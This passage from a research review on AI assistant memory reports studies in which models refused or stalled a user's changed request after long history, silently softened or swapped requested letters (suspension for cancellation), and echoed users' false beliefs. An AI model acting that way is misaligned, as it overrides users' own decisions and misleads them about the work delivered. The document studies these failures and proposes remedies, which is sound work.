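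The two sets of results are compatible, because a note that is missing its correction can be easy to retrieve and still easy to misread. But keeping the whole conversation isn't enough to make a weak model reliable. Qwen3-8B answered correctly less than 1% of the time when a memory conflicted with the evidence, even though it had the full dialogue.

Accurate memories can also lead to wrong answers, so removing false ones wouldn't be enough. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected questions whose memories were all accurate and relevant. Adding those memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. They give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. An assistant can reasonably use that fact to explain a new guideline in technical language, but it shouldn't use it to favour the treatment the cardiologist prefers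 when the patient's test results support another.

### When history outweighs the present request

An assistant can also give too much weight to a person's history when that person changes direction. In October 2026, *When History Overrides Intent* reported a test of this in six models. Each model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's past decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as an email offering Alex the job back after agreeing that removing him had been right.

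GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider instead. Five of the models also received the requests with no history and fulfilled all 130, so the requests alone don't explain why models withheld the message. Of the 197 messages that models delivered, 36% contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, most of which softened the message.

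A further experiment tested how such changes affect people. The 360 participants worked with a scripted assistant on a fictional investment, then told it to write a letter cancelling the investment. When the assistant complied, 88.3% sent the cancellation. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't point out the difference, 75% sent that letter and 11.7% sent a real cancellation. These participants were no more likely than the first group to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds. Eleven of the 45 who sent the suspension letter said afterwards they wanted to cancel.

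Asking permission before giving an opinion was more honest, but only 60.7% of participants in that group sent a letter, though every letter sent matched the participant's request. Some of those who didn't send one may have been glad of the pause, since even with the compliant assistant, 43.3% ended up preferring to suspend.

The experiments used history from one long conversation, so they don't show that notes from months ago would have the same effect. It also matters whether the person chose to let their history constrain later answers. In one public report the study collected, a programmer told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, it refused, and he was delighted. He had made the rule himself, as Alice did, but the executive had never asked to be held to anything.

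### A procedure for applying memories

These findings suggest treating different kinds of memory differently. An assistant can sort them under four labels:

| Label | Example | What it may change | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the user | Works as a cardiologist | Vocabulary, level of detail, practical arrangements | Which conclusion the evidence supports |
| Constraint | Is allergic to nuts | Any suggestion that could break it, whatever the topic | Answers in which it plays no part |
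| Preference | Likes short answers | Style, and the choice between acceptable options | Facts, and what the user has just asked for |
| Belief | Thinks antibiotics cure colds | Answers about the belief itself | Answers to factual questions |

The assistant can then apply them in five steps:

1. Label each memory, and record who said it and when. If the assistant corrected the user, keep the correction in the same note. When a memory could be a fact or a belief, as with "is good with money", treat it as a belief.
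2. Test whether it is relevant. Would the answer to this question be worse without it? Check constraints separately, against what the assistant is about to suggest. A request for "something to take to the office picnic" doesn't mention nuts, so a search for similar text could easily miss the allergy.
3. Keep beliefs out of factual answers. Settle what is true from the question and the evidence, then use facts and preferences to decide how to explain it.
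4. Let the present request override history, unless the user has set a rule for this situation. If the assistant disagrees, it can say so next to the work, but it shouldn't alter the work to match its own view.
5. Ask when the stakes are high and the memory would change what the assistant does. One short question is usually enough. Asking all the time would hold people up, as it did in the investment experiment.

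Suppose the user with the nut allergy asks for a satay recipe. She might be cooking for someone else, so the assistant shouldn't refuse because of her allergy. But a mistake could be dangerous, so it should mention the peanuts and ask whether she will be eating the dish.

### One factual question, with and without the procedure

A primary school teacher has four items in her profile. She teaches nine-year-olds, she likes short answers, she is allergic to nuts, and she learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. She asks whether astronauts can see the Great Wall with the naked eye. (Xiang and colleagues use a similar question to illustrate memory-induced sycophancy.)

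Without the procedure, the software might add her whole profile to the context. A similarity search would also retrieve the false belief, because it resembles the question more closely than anything else she has said. The assistant could then answer, "Yes, just as you learned at school!" Although she asked a neutral question, the answer would repeat her own mistake as if a second source had confirmed it, and she may teach it to thirty children on Monday.

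With the procedure, the assistant labels the items as a fact, a preference, a constraint and a belief. It drops the allergy as irrelevant and sets the belief aside while it works out the answer. It then uses her job and her preference for short answers to shape the explanation. It might say, "Not normally. The wall is long but very narrow, and similar in colour to the land around it. Spotting it from orbit would be like spotting a single hair from across your classroom." It could add that many people believe otherwise, which corrects her mistake without mentioning her profile.

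If she asks instead why she ever thought the wall was visible, the question is about her belief, so the assistant should use it. If her profile said that she was an astronomer, the assistant could use more technical language, but the answer should stay the same. There is a risk that it won't, because PersistBench found that deferring to a user's claimed expertise was a common failure.

The procedure still depends on how the system wrote the note. If it stored "the Great Wall is visible from space" without recording that the teacher believed this, the assistant could easily label it as a fact.

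### What the fixes cost

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, came closest to testing this procedure. In their Router Gate, one model labels each memory as a belief, a preference, a fact about the user or unclear, and labels the question as objective or personal. Fixed rules then keep the memory, drop it or rewrite it with a warning, such as a note that it is a belief and not an established fact. The gate reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44.0% with the gate and 13.5% with all memories removed, though some of the tasks are impossible without a memory.

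The gate had much less effect when a memory conflicted with evidence. Three of the four models still followed the memory at least 80% of the time. The gate also wasn't reliably better than adding a warning to every memory. All four models were small and fairly old, and the gate had no separate label for constraints, so the test provides little evidence about constraints such as allergies.

Ning and colleagues' MemAdapter has the model do more of the reasoning. For each memory, the model generates different tasks in which the memory might come up and notes what the memory could and couldn't justify in each. The model then sets limits for the current question, writes an answer and checks it against those limits. This takes extra processing for every answer.

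The table compares these methods with simpler ones. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Fix | Effect on misuse | Effect on useful memory | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use memories cautiously | Accuracy on conflicts with evidence up 31.6 with the full dialogue, 9.8 with one memory system | Personalised tasks down 13 to 21 | Xiang and colleagues |
| Ask the model "Are you sure?" | Average accuracy down 10 to 28 | Personalised tasks down 22 to 46 | Xiang and colleagues |
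| Warn that memories may be misconceptions | Sycophancy on moral questions down from 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall down from 73.6% to 72.6% | Bensal and colleagues |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too | Same measure down to 20.3% | Recall up to 75.2% | Bensal and colleagues |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead of notes | Same measure down to 12.8% | Recall up to 75.7% | Bensal and colleagues |
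| Retrieve only very similar memories | Leakage down from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories up from 20% to 97% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Have a second model choose the memories | Leakage down from 50% to 31%, sycophancy almost unchanged | Same failures up from 19% to 27% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| MemAdapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Average accuracy up 3 to 40 | Personalised tasks between 9 worse and 3 better | Ning and colleagues |

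Crude fixes mostly reduce one kind of failure by increasing another. Very strict retrieval prevents almost all leakage, but only because the system then uses almost no stored information. Asking "Are you sure?" worsened both leakage and the use of relevant information.

Better notes seem to be the improvement with the smallest tradeoff, because they reduced sycophancy without hurting recall. But an assistant can recall a fact from an old conversation and still use it badly. Extracting notes from the assistant's replies also tended to merge a misconception and its correction into one muddled opinion attributed to the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate and don't recommend them as a general replacement.

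Instructions can work if they are specific. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several prompts on five models. A prompt to ignore memories unless strictly necessary suppressed useful personalisation. They got a better balance with a prompt refined automatically using examples of failures. Its instructions are to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. These are similar to steps 2 and 3 above.

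GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in these tests, and its results suggest that some of the problems are fading. With simple retrieval and no added fix, it correctly handled 99.7% of conflicts between memory and evidence, and 92% of cases where a memory applied to something else. It did less well on factual questions where a stored memory suggested a wrong answer (74%) and on using memories to personalise an answer (76%). Some of those factual questions may be hard in themselves. Its average score still depended heavily on the memory system, at 85% with simple retrieval and 47% with LightMem.

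MemAdapter raised the model's score on factual questions with simple retrieval to 80%, but lowered its score on personalised tasks to 71%. That is probably a good trade for an assistant that answers medical questions, but probably not for one that recommends films.

Developers could also learn from users which uses of memory they welcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does this by showing people responses that use their stored memories in different ways and training on their choices. This should help with leakage, because people can usually tell when a reference to their marathon is out of place. It is less likely to help with sycophancy, because the teacher might well prefer the answer that agrees with what she learned at school.

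## How much to do for a person and how much to leave to them

Once an assistant has worked out which memories apply to a request, it still has to decide how much of the work to do. Suppose the runner asks for help with her next training plan. The assistant could write the whole plan, fill in the routine parts after she has set the goals, advise her on a plan she has drafted, or teach her to write one.

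How much the assistant should do depends on whether she wants a result, wants to learn a skill or wants to make a decision herself. If she only wants a plan to follow, the assistant should write it, and a lesson on recovery would waste her time. If she wants to learn to plan, a finished plan deprives her of practice. If she is deciding whether to race at all this year, she may want some facts about the course and her knee, but she will want to make the choice herself. People also want different things from different parts of one task. She might care a lot about which race to enter but have no interest in learning to calculate her pace.

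| Level of help | What the assistant does | What it leaves to her | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the task | Writes the plan and puts it in her calendar | Checking it | She wants the result |
| Do the routine parts | Fills in dates, distances and rest days | The race, the target time and how many days to run | She wants the result and a say in it |
| Advise | Sets out options, or comments on her draft | The decision and most of the work | She wants the decision |
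| Teach | Gives hints and explanations after she has tried | Nearly all of the work | She wants the skill |

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, describe a comparable scale for agents that act for someone continuously. At the bottom, the agent automates fragments of a task and the person makes the decisions. At the top, it runs a whole area of their affairs and they audit it afterwards. The same agent can work at different levels in different areas, and the person can withdraw the delegation at any level. Wu and colleagues propose to score such agents by

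AOI = U − λP

where U is the net value the agent delivers, P is the burden of overseeing it and λ sets how much that burden counts. For a given U, more involvement by the person always lowers the score. This makes sense for expense claims. It makes less sense if the runner happily spends an hour working out her own plan, because a developer could easily log that hour as supervision time, which is one of the things P includes.

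### Empowerment as a measure of influence

The objectives in the section on changing preferences all require an estimate of what the person wants. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by training assistants to increase people's empowerment, a technical term for how much a person's actions influence what happens next. People have a lot of empowerment when different actions would lead to different futures, and none when every action they could take would lead to the same outcome.

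Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how much better someone could predict the later state if they knew which action the person took. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) writes it as

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ]

where s is the current state, a is the person's action, s⁺ is a state some way into the future and E is the average over what might happen. If the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit.

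Suppose the runner chooses morning and evening runs equally often, and her assistant arranges the day around her choice. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5 before she chooses, and the one she picks has a probability of 1 afterwards. The ratio of these probabilities is 1/0.5 = 2, so her choice carries one bit. If the assistant has filled her mornings with meetings, she runs in the evening whatever she chooses, so the ratio is 1 and her choice carries zero bits. If she had four equally likely options and could carry out any of them, her choice would carry two bits.

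An assistant trained this way maximises the total over time:

ℰ = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Because the total includes later steps, the assistant has a reason to do things now that will give the person more influence afterwards. The paper calls this *effective* empowerment, because it is calculated from what the person actually tends to do. Much of the earlier work used the most influence that the person could possibly have, which is harder to compute.

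The paper also proves that over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that people can eventually reach any state. Real people's goals are far from evenly spread, so the result offers limited reassurance about any one person.

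Empowerment also differs from agency in two ways. Someone who always runs in the morning has no effective empowerment over the time of her runs, even if she is free every evening, because her choice is fully predictable. The measure also counts influence over any outcome, including ones people would rather not have within reach. One-tap burger ordering increases Alice's influence over her dinner but, as Wall argues, an enticing option can harm a person's autonomy.

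### Completing what is predictable

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turned this idea into Empower, a method for training a coding assistant. If almost anyone would type the same thing next, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

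To build the training data, they took finished programs and cut each one at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely the rest of the program was, token by token. They kept the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

which is the same as requiring the tokens' combined probability to stay above 2^(−η). They trained the assistant to write that continuation and nothing after it. Nobody had to rate anything or say what the program was for. (The programs themselves came from another model, Gemma-3-27B, standing in for human programmers.)

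Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, and a threshold η of one bit, so that the running product has to stay above 0.5:

| Token | Probability | Running product | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1296 | 2.95 |

The product stays above 0.5 for three tokens and then falls far below it, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

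The threshold strongly affects how much the assistant writes. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η at 0.32, which requires a product above about 0.8, so the assistant would stop after one token. In their study with people, they set η at 4, which requires a product above only 0.0625, so the assistant would write all four tokens, including the one that looked like a decision.

An inequality links empowerment to the next token's entropy, which is a measure of how unpredictable the token is. The mutual information between the next token and the later text can't exceed that entropy. A predictable token therefore has little influence on the later text, though an unpredictable one may have little too. For example, a programmer might be equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum", but the choice makes no important difference.

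Predictability is also a poor guide to what is at stake. If 95% of patients agree to an operation their surgeon recommends, their agreement has an entropy of only about 0.29 bits, but few patients would want an assistant to fill in the consent form for them because of that. Mistakes in code are usually easier to undo, so this weakness would matter more in a personal assistant that can spend money or send messages.

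### What 18 programmers preferred

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model. One had been trained with Empower, while the other had not and was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

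Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015), and people later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, which numbered about 208 per person, and 6.18% of the other assistant's 333. That works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so people seem to have preferred the one that did less for them.

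The reason isn't entirely clear. Empower's suggestions were about half as long (44 characters instead of 82), and people may simply have liked shorter interruptions. In the simulations, assistants limited to ten tokens had acceptance rates close to Empower's with two of the three models, although Empower helped the simulated programmer solve more problems. The study with people didn't compare Empower with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short. It also covered only half an hour of assisted work on competition-style problems, so it can't show how months of such help would affect someone's skill or habits.

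Still, Empower addresses a problem that working programmers recognise. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers, who rated their control over design and architecture much lower when working with AI. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. These are impressions, but they concern the decisions that Empower is meant to leave to the programmer.

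### Practice, habit and other people

A predictable step may be the one a learner needs to practise. A beginner learns from writing a standard loop, even though an experienced programmer gains nothing from typing it again. Empower's predictor estimates how a program will probably continue, but that estimate doesn't show whether the user could have written the code. Similarly, the runner's next rest day may be obvious to a coach, but the runner may still learn from working it out herself.

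Personalisation creates a different problem, because an assistant that predicts a user's choices better leaves fewer of them to her. Suppose a general model gives a probability of 0.3 to the runner choosing the riverside route on Sunday. With a threshold of one bit, her assistant would stop and ask. After a year of records, a personalised model might put the probability at 0.95, and the assistant would set the route itself. If it could predict all her choices that well, it would make 13 in a row before stopping to ask, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ about 0.49. If it then recorded its own choices as hers, it would become still more confident, which could lead to preference lock-in.

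Ellis and colleagues avoided this because their predictor knew nothing about the individual programmer. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, want agents to model a person's reasoning well enough to predict their intentions, and to make routine decisions on that basis. Many predictable choices aren't worth making again, and handing them over can be a good use of one's agency. But the runner should decide which choices those are. A developer could use the personalised model to choose what to suggest and a general one to choose where to stop, though the system would then ask more questions.

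Giving one person more influence can also take it from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her team to arrange their own work. This can happen without any intent because the assistant's objective doesn't include the team's convenience.

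They tested the idea in simulations on a five-by-five grid, where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued goals of their own. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left them with less influence than one acting at random would have. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on which actions the assistants could take. For assistants that inferred and pursued the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%. In some cases the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user.

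Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less. These are toy worlds, so the percentages don't measure how often a real assistant would harm a bystander. But the results do show that maximising one person's empowerment does not protect the people around them, who for a personal assistant would include the user's family and colleagues.

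### What help does to skill

The best controlled evidence on learning comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

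The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, or about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). They weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. All of them finished both tasks, though, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug.

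Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
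| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who had the assistant write code and then questioned it worked almost the same way as those who delegated everything, but scored more than twice as high. That result comes from only two people, so it deserves little weight. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites similar evidence from a supervised setting, where Contractor and Reves found that people who sought explanations saved time and did at least as well when working without help. According to the paper, effects are likely to vary with the task, the person's expertise and who does which part of the work.

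The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people failed to learn in an hour. The most direct evidence on whether people lose skills they already have comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes, 19 experienced endoscopists carried out 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and some after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

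A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before and after rates did not differ once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The AI therefore helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but left no lasting benefit or detectable loss.

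The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, not much smaller than the Polish one. The trial also had no separate control group, and some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Routine AI help can plausibly weaken an existing skill, but the evidence that it usually does is thin. The evidence that it can stop people learning a new skill is stronger. None of these studies used an assistant that adapted to the individual.

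As with the sailor who can't navigate by the stars, losing a skill matters for agency only if the person still needs it. An endoscopist still needs her skills whenever the system is off or misses something, and a programmer needs to be able to debug to check what an assistant has written. The runner probably doesn't need to know how to calculate her pace.

### Which kinds of reliance companies accept

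Anthropic trains Claude's values and behaviour using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which calls reliance acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. That changes if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

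The document also limits how far Claude should go beyond a request. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still fix it the user's way.

This standard fits the distinction between wanting a result and wanting a skill, and it leaves the choice with the person. Like Frankfurt's account, though, it works poorly for people whose reflection the assistant has already influenced, such as someone who has depended on it for so long that doing without it seems absurd. Still, people can notice some of what they lose. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group with AI also reported learning less, so asking them would have revealed some of the problem.

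OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included the example of a maths tutor whose developer tells the model to give hints instead of the answer. In February 2025, OpenAI said that models should empower users to make their own best decisions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that the company optimises for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

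OpenAI's explicit tests for reliance are narrower. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would test new models for emotional reliance as a standard part of its safety checks. Search Engine Journal reports that this means signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. A programmer who can no longer debug without help wouldn't meet that definition, nor would someone who lets an assistant make most of their decisions but feels no attachment to it. In the maths example, the developer protects the pupil's learning, but a user without such a developer has to ask for hints herself.

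### Setting the level of help and changing it

An assistant that works with someone for months can set the level separately for each kind of task:

1. Ask what the person wants when a new kind of task comes up. "Shall I write this, or would you like to work it out with me?" is usually enough. Save the answer for that kind of task only, since someone who wants to learn Spanish may have no wish to learn tax law.
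2. If they haven't said, do the routine parts and stop before anything that is costly to undo, commits them to something or affects other people. Judge this by what is at stake, however predictable their answer is.
3. If they want the skill, let them try first. Give a hint before a solution, leave them time to find their own errors, and follow any code or text with a question about how it works. They will sometimes want the answer anyway. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it regardless. The assistant should give the answer if they ask for it, and offer to come back to the lesson later.
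4. If they want the decision, set out the options and what each would involve before giving a recommendation, and don't fill in the choice in advance.
5. With their agreement, have them do a little of the work without help every few weeks. If they want to learn and are managing well, reduce the hints. If they have reached the level they wanted, offer to take over the routine parts. If a skill they need is slipping, tell them and let them choose what to do about it.
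6. Lower the level of help as soon as they ask. Raise it only when they agree to it, and never just because they keep accepting suggestions.
7. Ask again after a major change in their life, or if what they ask for no longer matches what they said they wanted.

The runner might say in March that she wants to learn to plan her own training. The assistant has her draft each week's plan, asks why she put two hard sessions together, and by June has little to correct. In September she has a baby and asks for a plan she can follow without thinking. The assistant writes the plan but leaves the choice of race to her.

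## How people can see, correct and remove what the system has learned

An assistant that relies on stored notes about a person will make mistakes if the notes are wrong. People can correct only the notes they know about, and there may be many they don't. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users and found that the users had explicitly asked it to save only 4% of them.

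### What the 2,050 memories contained

Outsiders can't look inside a company's memory system, so researchers had to get their data from users. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how 300 people used this right to get their ChatGPT records and donated them to researchers. Dash and colleagues analysed the records of 80 of these people, nearly all from the US and Europe.

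Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, it called an internal tool named "bio", and the call stayed in the record. The researchers collected these calls along with the user's message just before each one. They found memories for 65 of the 80 people.

| Finding | How the researchers measured it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved 96% on its own initiative | They searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that" | They would have missed a request in other words |
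| 28% held personal data as EU law defines it | GPT-4o labelled each memory | On a sample of 100, its labels agreed with people's only 74% of the time |
| 52% held psychological information | GPT-4o looked for desires, emotions, beliefs and other mental states | 73% of these recorded a desire, which includes ordinary preferences and goals |
| 84% grounding in what users had said | They checked how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history | The history included earlier memories, so one mistake could support another |

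The 84% is an average overlap in wording, so it doesn't mean that 84% of the memories were accurate. GPT-4o also judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

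Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT wouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. But 7% of the memories held data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory.

The records show what ChatGPT saved, but not whether people noticed, minded or later deleted it. Some people may be glad of a memory they never asked for. The sample was also small, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same result in a larger one. ChatGPT had saved 95% of the 7,051 memories in that study without an explicit request. The memories came from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study used a similar keyword search, so its figure has the same weakness.

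Zaman and Hoque also report that 41% of the memories disclosed health information. That is probably too high, since the same model gave 82% of the memories its lowest risk score, meant for text with no personal health data. Their examples, which are more informative, show that ChatGPT had turned questions about passing symptoms into lasting memories, such as that the user has a persistent dry cough.

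Both studies cover saved memories, which OpenAI began replacing with a synthesised profile in June 2026. Zaman and Hoque believe that OpenAI's data export no longer includes memories, which would make the studies difficult to repeat on the new system.

### What four assistants offer

The table compares controls that OpenAI, Google and Meta describe on their help pages, along with those Anthropic describes in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The entries for Gemini and Meta AI are based mainly on descriptions from spring 2026, and all four companies change these features often.

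| Control | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what it remembers | A summary that may omit details | Saved information and past chats | A list of topics, each of which opens | A list of saved details |
| Removing a fact | Delete it at every source | Delete the chats and disconnect the app that holds it | Delete the topic | Delete the detail |
| Seeing memory at work | Sources under an answer | A button to redo the answer without personalisation | Links to the past chats it used | A notice when it saves a detail |
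| Chats without memory | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Incognito Chat |
| Moving a profile | Exports chats, apparently without memories | Imports memories and chats | Imports and exports memories | Exports data, which can take up to 30 days |

### Seeing what the system has stored

If a system notifies people when it stores something about them, they can object while they still remember what they said and why. Meta AI shows "Memory updated" under the message, and tapping it opens the list of memories. ChatGPT had a similar notice for saved memories, but it didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tested it. They suggest naming the stored fact in the notice and adding buttons to undo or edit it.

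Notices stop working if there are too many of them. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved something about once every eleven messages, and people would soon dismiss a notice that frequent as they dismiss cookie banners. Anthropic reserves its notices for sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, which Claude doesn't store by default. If the user allows Claude to store them, a notice appears each time it does. With memory synthesis, the system may draw a conclusion from twenty conversations long after the last one ended, when the user isn't there to see a notice, so a short weekly list of changes would work better.

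A readable summary should show people everything the system has learned about them, including inferences they never stated. ChatGPT's summary can fail to do this because it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or from sources it doesn't display individually. The runner could read a harmless page about marathons and photography and reasonably assume that ChatGPT has learned nothing else about them.

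Even a complete list of memories may cover only part of what shapes a system's answers. Meta AI also personalises its answers using the person's age, gender and interests, which Meta works out partly from the posts and ads the person looks at across its products. If a system adapts by training separate model weights for each user, there is no list of what it has learned. A developer could test the adapted model and describe how it behaves, but the description might miss something.

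None of this helps people who appear in the memory of somebody else's AI system. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, has internal instructions to map its users' contacts, including people who don't use it. The runner's physiotherapist could be in such a map and have no settings page to check.

### Seeing which memory shaped an answer

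ChatGPT's list of sources can expose cross-domain leakage. If the marathon appears in a cover letter, the runner can open the source, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The list also doesn't show how each source affected the answer. It could include the teacher's profile, for example, without showing that the profile changed the answer about the Great Wall from "no" to "yes".

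Gemini's "Try without personalization" is better for that. The teacher can have her question answered again without her profile and compare the two answers. Some differences will be chance, since a model can word an answer differently each time, but a change in the conclusion is worth investigating. This would also work for per-user weights, because the developer can run the model without the adapter. However, people have to suspect a problem before they press the button, and memory-induced sycophancy rarely gives them a reason to suspect one.

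### Correcting, deleting and starting again

Correcting a false record protects people from acting on it or being judged by it. Editing a topic in Claude changes what it uses in every later conversation. In ChatGPT, the user types a correction into the summary, and the system determines how to work it in. One poster in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had used saved memories as a set of exact instructions and found the switch to a summary very disruptive. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates what people lose when they no longer control the wording.

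Correcting a mistake may also leave in place other entries that the system inferred from it. Suppose the runner removes "is training for a marathon" from her profile, but the system has already used it to infer "prefers early dinners". Unless the system recorded the source of each inference, it cannot identify the second entry as one to remove too.

Deletion fails in similar ways, and the rules vary between products. Deleting a chat with Claude doesn't remove the memories it produced, so the user has to delete those separately. Under Anthropic's older system, deleting a chat also removed it from the memory summary, so someone who learned the old rule could now leave a memory behind without realising. Meta AI may still mention a deleted detail if the user talked about it recently. Deleting an email from an account connected to Gemini may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

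A reset is for someone who wants a fresh start, perhaps after a divorce or an illness. Claude's reset permanently deletes every memory. Claude also offers a pause, which keeps existing memories but neither uses them nor adds new ones. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" keeps past chats, so the system may rebuild much of the same profile from them if the user turns memory back on. A full reset would erase the record of the runner's nut allergy along with her old race plans, so an assistant should first offer to keep constraints and commitments.

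### Keeping parts of a life apart

Separate spaces stop information from crossing between parts of someone's life, without relying on the model to judge what is relevant. Each Claude project has its own memory. ChatGPT offers project-only memory, which stops information from entering or leaving the project. But this blocks useful facts too, so a project for planning office parties might not include an allergy mentioned elsewhere. People also have to sort their conversations in advance, and some don't fit neatly into one space. With per-user weights, the developer would need a separate adapter for each space.

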